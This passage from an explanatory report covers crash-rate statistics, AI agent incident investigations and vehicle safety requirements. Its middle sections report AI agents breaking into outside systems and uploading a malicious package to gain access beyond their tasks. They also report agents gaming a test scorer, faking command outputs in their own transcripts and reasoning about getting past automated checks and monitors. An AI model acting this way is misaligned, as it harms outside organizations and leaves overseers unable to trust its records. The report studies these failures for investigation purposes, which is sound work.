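### Objections to the comparison

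Waymo made this comparison itself, so independent work matters. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) analyzes crashes from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers estimated that people would normally have reported to the police only 22% of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated vehicles on public roads. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars were in 64 crashes of the kind people would report, a rate 68% lower than human drivers'. Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure.

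Deciding which crashes a person would have reported takes judgment, but the count would have to be about 200 instead of 64 to erase the difference. The size of the benefit is less certain. In San Francisco, IIHS found a crash rate only 35% lower than human drivers', while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there. The two figures cover different years and kinds of crash, so they could both be right. In Austin, where there was little data, IIHS found a rate 4% higher than human drivers'.

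IIHS still had to rely on Waymo for the mileage, but Waymo would need to have overstated its miles more than fivefold for its true injury rate to be as high as the benchmark. California's new mileage filings should allow a partial check of Waymo's figures.

The average human driver is a low standard because the benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars without modern safety features. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes an insurance study that partly addresses this by using newer cars as a second benchmark. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer bodily-injury claims than the newer cars. The reinsurer Swiss Re led the study in collaboration with Waymo. Nobody has made the same comparison with sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

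Robotaxis also travel empty between rides, so they sometimes carry fewer people who could be hurt. This probably explains some of the reduction in injuries, but not most of it. Air bags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes in which an air bag deployed fell by the same 82%.

The comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, because police databases don't count vehicles that weren't hit either. If a robotaxi stops in a traffic lane and two other cars collide while swerving around it, the crash doesn't count against Waymo. The long stops during the San Francisco power cut would appear only if they led to a collision with one of the stopped cars.

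The data also can't yet show whether Waymo prevents deaths. Fatal crashes are so rare that demonstrating reliability could take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, according to an estimate cited by Zheng and colleagues. Waymo includes deaths in its serious-injury category but does not test them separately.

Waymo's figures combine many versions of its software. Waymo argues that most of its miles are recent and that dividing them by version would leave too few crashes to analyze. Both points are true, but they also mean a bad update could go unnoticed. Waymo has had about one serious-injury crash per 90 million miles. If a new version tripled that rate, there would still be only about one such crash every 30 million miles.

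None of these objections seems strong enough to overturn the main result. On the streets where they operate, Waymo's cars have been in far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers.

### What a rate can tell us about one failure

A fleet's low crash rate does not make its software less likely to be at fault in a particular crash. Suppose two fleets drive the same distance. The first has 100 crashes, 20 of them caused by its software, and the second has 10 crashes, 8 of them caused by its software. The second fleet is much safer, but if one of its cars crashes, there is an 80% chance that the software caused it, compared with 20% for the first fleet. An investigator still has to diagnose the crash from its own records.

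A system can have a low injury crash rate and still have a serious fault that has not yet hurt anyone. Waymo's injury crash rate in Austin is 84% below the benchmark, yet its cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses there. Investigators can also establish that a fault exists without calculating a rate. A single crash was enough to show that Cruise's software could drag a pedestrian.

Mileage can put a limit on how common an unseen failure is. If a failure happens at random, on average r times per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e<sup>−rn</sup>. This drops to 5% when rn is about 3, so after n miles without the failure, an analyst can be 95% confident that its rate is below 3/n. For 271.3 million miles, that limit is about one failure per 90 million miles.

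That limit is less reassuring for a large fleet. Waymo passed 200 million miles in February 2026 and reached 271.3 million by the end of June. At that pace, a failure that happens once in 90 million miles would occur about twice a year. The limit also holds only if the software and the roads stay the same and someone would have noticed and reported any such failure.

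## Failures of AI software agents and what their transcripts show

A software agent is a language model that works through a task by running commands on a computer and reading the results. Its transcript lists the commands, their outputs and often the reasoning that the model wrote before each action. The transcript may therefore give a reason for an action in plain English, whereas Uber's log of the Tempe crash shows that the software classified the pedestrian as a bicycle but not why.

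AI companies keep most transcripts private. But in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into real organizations' systems during tests of hacking ability. The detailed reports that followed are useful for judging how far a post-mortem can rely on an agent's stated reasons.

### How transcripts differ from vehicle logs

A transcript is a state record, but its times can be poor. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, received transcripts with only approximate start and end times. It estimated the rest from moments when an agent happened to see the time, and assumed that the steps in between took equally long:

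t = t<sub>1</sub> + (t<sub>2</sub> − t<sub>1</sub>) × (k − k<sub>1</sub>) / (k<sub>2</sub> − k<sub>1</sub>)

Here k is the step number, and the agent saw the time at steps k<sub>1</sub> and k<sub>2</sub>. If it saw 10:00 at step 100 and 10:30 at step 160, the formula gives 10:10 for step 120. If step 101 was a command that ran for 20 minutes, the true time at step 120 was about 10:23.

METR tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating each from its neighbors. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within 5 minutes. But known times tend to cluster, so the test is weak evidence of accuracy in long stretches without any, where errors may reach hours. The estimates are accurate enough to follow an attack that lasted days, but often too imprecise to show which of two agents made a discovery first.

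There is also far more material. Roughly 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many of their transcripts were millions of words long.

Kim and colleagues assumed that nobody had corrupted their drone logs. That assumption is less safe for AI agents' transcripts, because the agents under investigation altered some of their own records. METR found faked command outputs in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All were small, obvious tests, but METR's first scan for deception missed them, and METR could not rule out subtler cases.

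### Whether stated reasons explain an action

A model's stated reasons have a good case for being taken seriously. The model writes them before it acts, so they can shape the action, whereas a driver usually explains a crash afterward. They can also reveal a false belief that the actions alone would not show, and they often contain admissions. One of OpenAI's agents acknowledged that attacking outside systems was beyond its task, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

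A model's written reasoning may leave out part of what led to an action, or justify something the model would have done anyway. Even an honest account can be wrong, because a model may be unable to identify what caused its own behavior.

An agent's stated reason for an action can be tested by running the model again from that point in the transcript with different evidence. If an agent writes that it is attacking a system because the system is simulated, and that is its real reason, it should stop when the evidence shows that the system is real. Usually only the developer can re-execute the model in this way. Without this test, the agent's written reasoning is better evidence of what it had noticed than of why it acted.

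### What METR received from OpenAI

OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks with an automatic scorer. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be broken in the intended way. Many agents therefore had impossible tasks and looked for ways to cheat.

Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They had about 1.2 million entries from the message board, most of them fragments of files, and about 1,300 transcripts.

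The first set had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. To find out how much was missing, METR took random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. It found few of those agents, and a larger check by OpenAI suggested the set held only about 30% of the activity related to the attack. OpenAI then ran a simpler, broader search and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which METR already had.

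METR repeated the check with 100 messages. It traced 93 to the exact command that posted them and another six to a likely author, and failed to trace one. With one miss in 100, the true share of messages by missing agents could be as high as about 5%. Some transcripts also had gaps, so METR estimated that it covered a bit over 90% of activity on the board. The check can't reveal agents that never posted there.

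Outsiders can use this method whenever they have two sets of records that cover some of the same events. For example, they could take a random sample of robotaxi crashes from police records and count how many also appear in the federal records.

### What METR concluded about motive

METR used a language model to label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of the attack. An agent could have several. The most common were:

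| Reason found in the transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords and keys | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |

At least 86 agents must have had both of the top two reasons (97 + 89 − 100 = 86), so the counts can't show which mattered more. The model also picked a main motive for each agent, which was understanding the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or transcripts for roughly 30%.

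METR concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by understanding the scorer rather than stealing answers. It did not have time to check the labels in detail, and it warned that the two motives were often hard to separate. For example, an agent might seek another agent's transcript to learn how the scorer worked.

The agents' situation supports METR's conclusion. They had already worked out the answers they needed to submit, but believed that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject answers obtained in an unintended way. OpenAI's setup had no such check. Agents with this false belief had more reason to seek information about the scorer than another copy of the answers. METR's conclusion seems right for the group but is less certain for any one agent, and agents that joined at other times may have had different motives.

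Earlier public accounts gave a simpler motive. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes the agents as breaking in to steal solutions. Someone with only Hugging Face's server logs could reasonably have concluded the same, since the agents were searching private datasets. Finding the false belief required the agents' written reasoning.

METR also looked for attempts to hide from people, and found that agents often reasoned about getting past automated checks but rarely about deceiving humans. The clearest examples of deception were harmless-sounding descriptions attached to malicious files. This finding is weaker than the one about motive because GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of the reading, was also the model behind about 5% of the attacking agents. In one case, it failed to make clear that such a description was deceptive.

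### What METR could not determine

About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had since deactivated. METR could not question the model or run it again, so METR could not test whether the agents would have left Hugging Face alone if they had known that nobody was checking their transcripts. METR also could not explain why many agents stopped at the same moment on July 12.

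The agreed scope excluded other questions, including how training had produced the behavior, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and what happened when agents broke into OpenAI's own systems after July 13. OpenAI set the dates, could remove non-public information from the report, and allowed only 30 word-for-word excerpts of reasoning. METR said OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report noted it.

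In comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, the report's page on the forum LessWrong, one reader argued that an investigation on these terms was not independent and called for access like the NTSB's. The NTSB also relies on companies for data, as it did with Uber, but the comparison is fair in one respect, because the NTSB can issue subpoenas and METR could only ask. The criticism applies more to the investigation's scope than to its findings, because METR got OpenAI to fill the largest gap in the data and published much that was unflattering to the company.

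### Anthropic's change of mind

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its Claude models had entered three organizations' systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic judged the incidents closer to operational failures than to bad behavior by the models, which had repeatedly called their surroundings a simulation.

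In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that withdrew this judgment. Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models said. It also added a fourth incident, from January, which its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

The assessment described the models as reckless, meaning that they kept pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. In the most serious incident, the model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

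Anthropic showed each command output from that run, without the rest of the transcript, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. In its reasoning during the original run, the model had treated only 1% that way and had described 72% as part of a simulation. This is good evidence that context distorted the model's judgment, but the comparison exaggerates the bias somewhat because the copies had not read the instructions that described a simulation, and Anthropic asked them directly whether the output looked real.

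### How Anthropic told recklessness from concealment

The most informative tests were reruns from just before a harmful decision. The table compares Mythos 5 with Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target.

| Evidence added to the transcript | Share of reruns that went ahead |
|---|---|
| **Mythos 5** | |
| None | About 45% |
| Signs that the system was real | About 45% |
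| A statement that it was on the public internet | 0% |
| **Opus 4.7** | |
| None | 69% |
| A record of a long-established business | 67% |
| A notice that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A direct instruction not to access it | 0% |

When there were signs that the system was real, Mythos 5 wrote that the system might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11% without them, yet it went ahead with the upload just as often. So its stated belief in a simulation does not explain why it continued. It abandoned the upload only when the evidence that the system was real was unambiguous, which fits recklessness better than an intention to harm. Even then, in 22% of reruns, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

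The reason Opus 4.7 gave, that the company was real but part of the exercise, is better supported. More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, but evidence that the model had no permission did.

Anthropic found no attempt to conceal actions in any of the four incidents. It is less clear whether Mythos 5 reported its beliefs honestly. When Anthropic paused the run and asked about real-world harm, the model acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time, but 27% of the time when told that its answer was private. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into words also showed signs of "this is real" in 44 of 234 actions where the model had called its surroundings simulated. These tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats their results as weak evidence.

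A single transcript can make a model's judgment look more reliable than it is. The third model, an unreleased research model, recognized a real company's name and stopped its attack, but in reruns from that moment it backed off within 10 turns only 5.5% of the time. If each further 10 turns carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would stop within 100 turns in 1 − 0.945<sup>10</sup>, or about 43%, of cases. If its decisions were closely linked, it might almost never stop.

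All these reruns began partway through an attack, so they may overstate how persistent the models would be from a fresh start.

### A company examining its own model

Anthropic chose the tests, ran them on its own models and used language models to grade many of the answers. It also stood to benefit from concluding that the behavior was not a new kind of misalignment and that newer models were better. But it retracted a claim that had favored it and said that leaving some safety training out of Mythos 5 was probably a mistake.

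It also published the Mythos 5 transcript and signed an agreement giving METR wide access for at least eight weeks. Readers can use the transcript to check whether the model ignored signs that the system was real, but not to check the rerun figures or the readings of the model's internal activity.

Readers should be careful with a model's reasoning, because it can persuade them as well as automated monitors. One monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it had access to the model's reasoning, and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning. The research model's reasoning had the opposite effect, and the monitor detected the harm only because the model had described it. A sensible approach is to read the actions alone first, then together with the reasoning.

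### What outsiders could see

OpenAI's technical account of the Hugging Face attack is 37 pages long and METR's report is 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, validated its key findings. Hugging Face also reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the attackers from its own logs.

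These outside traces can confirm that an attack happened, when, and what it reached, but not what instructions the agents had or what they wrote to themselves. The PyPI package, for example, was public for less than an hour, and a malicious package doesn't show that its author was a model that had been told it was in a simulation. Only the companies hold the full transcripts, the training data and the models themselves.

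### When the reasoning is no longer visible

The advantage of transcripts over vehicle logs may not last. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026), in *Loss of Oversight*, a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute, warn that AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. This could happen, for example, if models come to solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning.

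A transcript without written reasoning is much more like a drone log. It would still show that OpenAI's agents searched Hugging Face, but readers could easily miss the false belief about the scorer. Developers could still test explanations by rerunning a model with altered evidence, which doesn't depend on the model's own account. Outsiders would lose more because they usually can't run these tests.

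### What an incident report should contain

According to The Decoder, METR has proposed that companies log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Investigators would ask what motives drove the behavior and how training and deployment produced them. Ideally, independent researchers would do this work or at least review it.

The questions METR agreed with OpenAI make a reasonable outline for a report:

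- which models took part, and whether the company had deployed them;
- what instructions they had;
- what they did, in order;
- what reasoning they gave, and how it changed;
- whether they tried to conceal anything;
- whether they worked together;
- whether the test itself encouraged the behavior.

A report should also explain how the investigators chose the transcripts, how much of the activity is missing and whether any entries are false. For each claim about motive, it should state whether the evidence is the model's words, its actions or a rerun. If Anthropic had done this in July, readers would have known that its claim about what the models believed came only from the models' reasoning.

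## Turning findings into requirements

A finding such as "the driver was distracted" explains a crash, but engineers can't learn from it what the next car must do differently, and outsiders can't use it to check whether that car does it. Both need a requirement, which is a statement of what a system must do that is precise enough to check against a record.

### From a sentence to a requirement

After the San Antonio crash, the NTSB recommended that Ford's driver monitoring warn about "accumulated short distractions over a prolonged period of time." The aim is sensible, but two engineers could read that sentence and build very different systems. To make it checkable, they would have to settle:

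- the variables, such as the direction of the driver's gaze;
- the condition, such as looking at the road for at least 2 seconds;
- the time limit, such as within any 5 seconds;
- the permitted exceptions, such as when the car is parked.

The resulting requirement might read, "While hands-free mode is on and the car is moving, the car must sound an alert if the driver looks at the road for less than 2 seconds in any 5-second period." The numbers are illustrative and don't come from Ford or a regulator.

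Some words in a requirement have no measurable equivalent. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) gives the example "never cause a collision in traffic." Deciding who caused a collision means deciding who was liable, so the paper replaces "cause" with "be in." Anyone can check the new version, but it means something different, because a car that is rear-ended at a red light now breaks the rule. The two versions can give very different counts. Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in automated mode in the 18 months before Tempe, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit Uber's.

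### Temporal logic and margins

Engineers often write requirements in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about how recorded values change over time. Its two most useful operators are G ("always") and F ("eventually"). For example,

G<sub>[0,5]</sub> (speed ≤ 55)

means that the speed stays at or below 55 mph for the next 5 seconds. With F instead of G, the speed only has to be that low at some moment in those 5 seconds. Reimann, Bray and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios*, used the notation to define a class of dangerous traffic situations from an international standard.

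Checking a complete saved log against such a formula is called offline monitoring. It doesn't require a simulator or any of the car's software, because a short program or a person can check the readings one by one.

The check can also produce a margin, which engineers call robustness. As *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) explains, a positive margin means that the record meets the requirement, a negative margin means that the record violates it, and zero is inconclusive. The size of the margin shows by how much the record meets or violates the requirement. For a speed limit, the margin at each moment is the limit minus the speed. For "always", the overall margin is the smallest of these values, because a single violation breaks the requirement. For "eventually", it is the largest.

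Suppose a rule forbids BlueCruise from driving more than 10 mph above the posted limit. (The NTSB asked Ford for "appropriate speed tolerances" but gave no figure.) At the recorded impact speeds, the margins are

San Antonio: (70 + 10) − 74.7 = 5.3 mph

Philadelphia: (45 + 10) − 72.4 = −17.4 mph

The San Antonio car meets this rule and the Philadelphia car breaks it. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves, for a family of such formulas, that the result stays the same if every reading is wrong by less than the margin. So a speed error of 5 mph would not change either result, but an error of 6 mph could change the San Antonio result.

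The posted limits come from road signs because neither car stored the limit its system had detected. The check can therefore show that the Philadelphia car exceeded the posted limit, but not that its software failed to apply a limit it had detected.

### The San Antonio driver's last 5 seconds

The driver-monitoring module in the San Antonio car recorded where the driver was looking five times a second. In the last 5 seconds, he looked at the center dashboard screen for 1.4 seconds, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.6, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.0 and the road for 0.2. That makes 4 seconds on the screen and 1 second on the road. One passage of the NTSB's report gives his total time on the road as no more than 0.4 seconds, but the glances add up to 5 seconds only if that total was 1 second.

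Ford's system alerts a driver who looks away continuously for 5 seconds, and a 0.2-second look at the road resets its timer. This driver's longest recorded glance away lasted 1.6 seconds, far too short to trigger an alert. The module rated him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

The illustrative rule of at least 2 seconds on the road in any 5 gives the opposite result, since he was 1 second short. Ordinary signal temporal logic can't express this rule. It can require that something holds throughout a period or at least once, but it has no way to add up separate glances. Chen and colleagues created an operator, C, that does:

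C<sub>[0,5]</sub><sup>2</sup> (gaze on road)

Their margin for C measures how much the signal's values could change, not how many seconds are missing. For gaze, which is either on the road or not, the number of missing seconds is more informative. It also helps to count how many readings would have to be wrong. The driver was looking at the road in 5 of the 25 readings and needed 10, so the result would change only if the module had misread at least 5.

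The table applies five rules to the same driver. Two of them are among the requirements for a top rating from Euro NCAP, a European program that rates new cars for safety.

| Rule | What the record shows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ford: alert after 5 seconds of continuous looking away | Longest glance 1.6 seconds | Not triggered |
| Euro NCAP: alert after 3 seconds of continuous looking away | Longest glance 1.6 seconds | Not triggered |
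| NHTSA guideline for in-car devices: no glance away over 2 seconds | Longest glance 1.6 seconds | Met by 0.4 seconds |
| Illustration: at least 2 seconds on the road in any 5 | 1 second on the road | Broken by 1 second |
| Euro NCAP: alert after a total of 10 seconds away in 30 | 10 to 13 seconds away | Can't be determined |

The total in the last row is lower than the NTSB's, which is 14 to 20 seconds in the last 30. The NTSB added the 4 recorded seconds to two earlier glances of 5 to 8 seconds each, which had set off alerts at 29 and 8 seconds before impact. But the first alert sounded only after the driver had looked away for 5 to 8 seconds, so most of that glance came before the 30-second period. Only about 1 second of it certainly falls inside, which gives a total of 10 to 13 seconds.

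That still reaches Euro NCAP's limit, but a 2-second look at the road resets the count. For most of that half minute, the telematics data show only when alerts sounded, so nobody knows whether the driver looked up for 2 seconds between them.

### A threshold chosen after the crash

Anyone who already knows that the driver looked at the road for 1 second can choose a higher threshold and be certain that the crash will break the rule. That the crash breaks the illustrative rule is therefore not evidence that 2 seconds is the right threshold.

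It also doesn't show that an alert would have prevented the crash. The rule allows at most 3 seconds of looking away in any 5-second period. Counting only the recorded glances, the driver exceeded that limit about 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 40 meters from the Honda. In a simulator study that the NTSB cites, drivers took an average of 1.5 seconds to respond to a hazard after short glances away and 2 seconds after long ones. An alert 1.2 seconds before impact would probably have come too late. The alert could have come sooner if he had also been looking away just before the recording began, but there is no record of whether he was.

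The larger problem is false alarms. Attentive drivers also look away from the road, to check mirrors or read signs. An hour of driving contains 720 five-second periods. If attentive drivers broke the rule in 1% of them, the car would sound about seven false alarms an hour, and drivers might learn to ignore the alarms.

Only records of ordinary driving can show the real rate at which a rule would bother other drivers. The Ford module is a poor source of these records because it saves gaze data only when an air bag system activates, the driver slows suddenly or emergency braking engages. Ford's telematics covers uneventful trips, but Ford holds those data. An outsider can therefore show that a rule would have caught this driver but can't estimate how often it would bother others.

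Alerts can be frequent. The NTSB cites a study of real driving with systems that require hands on the wheel, in which drivers got a first hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average, or about every 3 minutes at 60 mph. Those warnings were not necessarily false alarms, but a car that added a second rule of this kind could alert its driver very often.

### When the record measures the wrong thing

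The monitoring system recorded the Philadelphia driver's gaze on the windshield for all of the last 5 seconds, so she met the illustrative rule by a margin of 3 seconds. Yet she didn't react to the stopped cars, and a photograph taken 2 seconds before impact shows her holding what looks like a phone.

NTSB investigators had a test driver sit in the same position in the same model of car and look at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. The driver-monitoring system consistently recorded that he was looking at the windshield. Its camera is on the steering column, facing the driver, so it can't see an object between the wheel and the windshield.

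A stricter threshold would not help here, because even a rule requiring 5 seconds out of 5 would pass this driver. The rule uses the wrong variable. It relies on gaze toward the windshield, which the car can measure, to judge whether the driver is watching the road. The NTSB therefore asked Ford to distinguish looks at the road from looks at objects between the driver and the road. Euro NCAP already requires systems to detect a phone held near the top of the wheel.

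### Uber's changes as requirements

Ford's rule for distraction was too weak, but in Tempe a requirement was missing altogether. Uber had not designed its software to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The software could predict such a person's path from their movement, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. A search for broken parts won't find a missing requirement. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) lists missing requirements, human error and flawed assumptions among the sources of danger that an analysis should look for.

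The missing requirement might be that the system must predict the path of anyone crossing the road, wherever they cross. A checkable version might require the position predicted for one second ahead to be within 1 meter of the person's actual position. At 5.2 seconds before impact, the software predicted that the object would stay where it was. If the woman walked at a steady 1.6 meters per second, then one second later the prediction was off by 1.6 meters, so the margin is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6 meters. The 1-meter limit is another threshold chosen after the crash, and a real limit would need testing on ordinary traffic.

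Uber's own changes, which the NTSB describes, can be written in the same way.

| Requirement | What happened in Tempe |
|---|---|
| When an object's classification changes, the system must keep using its earlier positions to predict its path. | The system discarded them at every change. |
| When the system recognizes an emergency, it must brake at once, even if it can't avoid the collision. | The system held back braking for 1 second, then planned only a gentle slowdown. |
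| Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking must stay on in automated mode. | Both were off. |

The log strongly supports requiring the software to keep the history, because it shows the failure directly several times. But this change might not be enough, since the software predicted the wrong path even when it had some history. The requirement probably has to be combined with the missing one about people crossing anywhere.

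A requirement to brake at once when a crash is unavoidable needs a time limit before anyone can check it. With a limit of 0.1 seconds, the Tempe system was at least 0.9 seconds late. The logged speeds support the claim that earlier braking would have reduced the impact speed, but not that the woman would have escaped.

One crash also can't show how many needless emergency stops the 1-second pause had prevented. Uber told the NTSB that removing the pause, along with its other changes, had not increased false alarms. That is the right kind of evidence, but there was little of it. When Uber resumed road testing, it used a 1-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph, while the Tempe cars had driven at up to 45 mph. At higher speeds, a car has to judge objects from farther away, where mistakes are more likely.

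**Leaving Volvo's system on.** A second, separate system might catch what the first one misses, but the log can't show what Volvo's system would have done, because it was off. Uber and Volvo had thought the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes couldn't choose between conflicting commands. To run both, Uber had to change its radar frequency and agree with Volvo on which system would take priority in which situation. A new requirement often needs others to make it work, and it can clash with existing ones, as with the conflicting rules behind the school-bus failures in Austin.

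### Requirements for the organization

All of Uber's changes above concern the car. A company that fixes only the car may keep producing similar faults, a pattern that MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* compares to whack-a-mole. The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) to avoid this. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), she argues that most safety tools are 50 to 70 years old and assume a set of accident causes that is no longer complete.

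CAST treats an accident as a failure of control. Every part of the system, from the brakes to the regulator, is supposed to keep something within safe limits, and the analyst asks why those limits didn't hold. The main steps in Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* are:

1. List the events leading up to the loss.
2. Define the system and the hazard.
3. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each part and what information comes back.
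4. Analyze the physical process.
5. Work upward through the higher levels, including managers and regulators.
6. Look at how the levels communicated, and whether the system had drifted toward greater risk over time.
7. Write recommendations.

Outsiders can do a CAST analysis from public records. An MIT OpenCourseWare assignment has students do one from a published accident report and compare their results with the official ones. The assignment tells them to define the hazard as a state of the whole system, not as the behavior of one part. For Tempe, "a test car comes too close to a person to avoid hitting them" is a better definition than "the software misclassifies a pedestrian", which is too narrow because the operator, the company and the state could all have helped prevent the hazard.

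The findings in the NTSB's final report supply much of what such an analysis needs. The requirements in the last column are illustrations.

| Who was in control | What the NTSB found | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's managers | Inadequate procedures for assessing risk | Before any road test, list the software's known limitations and a safeguard for each |
| Uber's managers | Ineffective oversight of operators | Review video of every operator each week, and stop anyone who repeatedly looks at a phone from operating a car |
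| Arizona's transportation department | Insufficient oversight of testing | Approve no test until the company has submitted its list of limitations and safeguards |

The first of these could have exposed the missing requirement before the crash. Someone listing the software's limitations would have had to write "does not expect people to cross outside crosswalks" and then name a safeguard. The only safeguard available was the operator, which would have led them to ask how Uber knew that operators were watching the road.

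The NTSB ranked the causes differently, naming the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and the company's failings as contributing factors. According to the MIT material, believing in a single root cause gives an illusion of control, and people who look for one usually settle on operator error or technical failure. A reader who stopped at the first sentence of the NTSB's probable cause would learn only that operators should not use their phones, although the full report covers much more.

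An analyst using CAST still has to decide where to stop. Its requirements for an organization are also harder to check than requirements for a car. A vehicle log can show when braking began, but only company documents can show whether a manager reviewed a video, and outsiders rarely see those documents. Even these may be unreliable, because a manager can sign off a review without watching the video.

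### How standards bring field failures back into the safety argument

Developers of automated cars increasingly justify their systems with a safety case, which is an evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. A crash may contradict part of that argument, and two standards cover what should happen next.

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers dangers that arise when nothing has broken but the design can't cope with a situation. It also covers misuse that a developer could reasonably foresee. The Tempe software and the Ford drivers' inattention both fall within its scope. Under the standard, developers search for dangerous situations before release and keep monitoring vehicles in the field. If a crash reveals a situation that nobody had considered, the developer adds it to the known ones and reassesses the risk.

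UL 4600, from the standards organization UL, covers autonomous products more generally. It prescribes topics that a safety case must address and, according to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024), requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements that test whether the safety case's claims remain true once the product is in use. The paper notes that frequent software updates and changes in the surroundings can invalidate a safety case, but that a developer who spots a weakness early can send a fix to the whole fleet before anyone is hurt.

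*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) connects such measurements to a model of risk, using an aircraft that taxis itself as an example. When a measured value differs from the model's assumed value, the developer revises the risk assessment.

Crash counts would have been a poor indicator in Tempe, because no Uber car hit a pedestrian in any of the 37 earlier incidents. Counting how often people crossed outside crosswalks would have been better, because it would have tested the assumption that people cross at crosswalks. A few hours of city driving would probably have been enough to disprove that assumption.

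But Uber could not have relied on its software to do the counting. The software never classified the woman in Tempe as a pedestrian, so she would not have appeared in its count. When an indicator depends on the system it is meant to test, the system's failures can make the indicator look better. A person reviewing a sample of the video would have caught cases like hers.

The standards also leave many decisions to the company. UL's *Intent and key principles* explains that UL 4600 sets no performance criteria and doesn't define pass or fail. That is understandable for a standard covering many kinds of product, but a developer can follow the process and still choose a lenient threshold. Outsiders usually don't see the threshold or the measurements.

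Cryptography might eventually help with the measurements. *Monitoring in the Dark* (2025) describes how to check a log against a temporal-logic requirement using garbled circuits, which let two parties compute a result together without showing each other their data. A regulator could in principle learn whether a car met a requirement without seeing where it had been. The method would not reveal whether the company had supplied a genuine log, so someone would still have to compare the log with an independent record, as the NTSB did with Volvo's data in Tempe.

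## Turning findings into tests, and checking that a fix worked

An old log can show that one version of the software broke a requirement, but not whether the next version will. To find out, engineers turn the failure into a test and run the new version through it. After the release, they check whether the failures on the road have stopped. Both steps involve the sixth premise, that the lesson still holds after the software changes.

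Waymo's robotaxis passed stopped school buses many times in 2025 and 2026. Cameras on the buses recorded many of the incidents independently of the company, and Waymo changed its software during that period, so outsiders can try to judge whether the fix worked.

### The Atlanta video

A US school bus that is loading or unloading children flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm, a stop sign on its left side. Every state requires cars in both directions to stop on a two-lane road without a median, but state laws differ for wider roads.

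On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo car approached a stopped school bus in Atlanta from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and down the other side past the stop arm. A local television station broadcast video of the incident, and NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17.

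### From one failure to a test

A test needs a starting situation, a script for everything the system doesn't control, and a requirement the system must meet to pass. For Atlanta, the starting situation is the car on the side street and the bus with its signals on. The script covers what the bus and the students do. The requirement might be, "The car must not pass the bus until the red lights are off and the stop arm is back in."

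In an exact replay, the developer can feed the car's stored sensor data to the new software, as Uber did after the Tempe crash. This can show whether the new version would have set off at the same moment, but not whether it would have waited until the last student was clear, because the car recorded the later data while going around the bus.

Software can also pass an exact replay for the wrong reason. If engineers added a rule against turning left across the front of a school bus, the new version would pass the Atlanta test, but it might still drive past a bus it approached from the front.

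**Variations.** To catch such narrow fixes, engineers change the situation a little at a time. A family of tests built around the Atlanta incident might vary:

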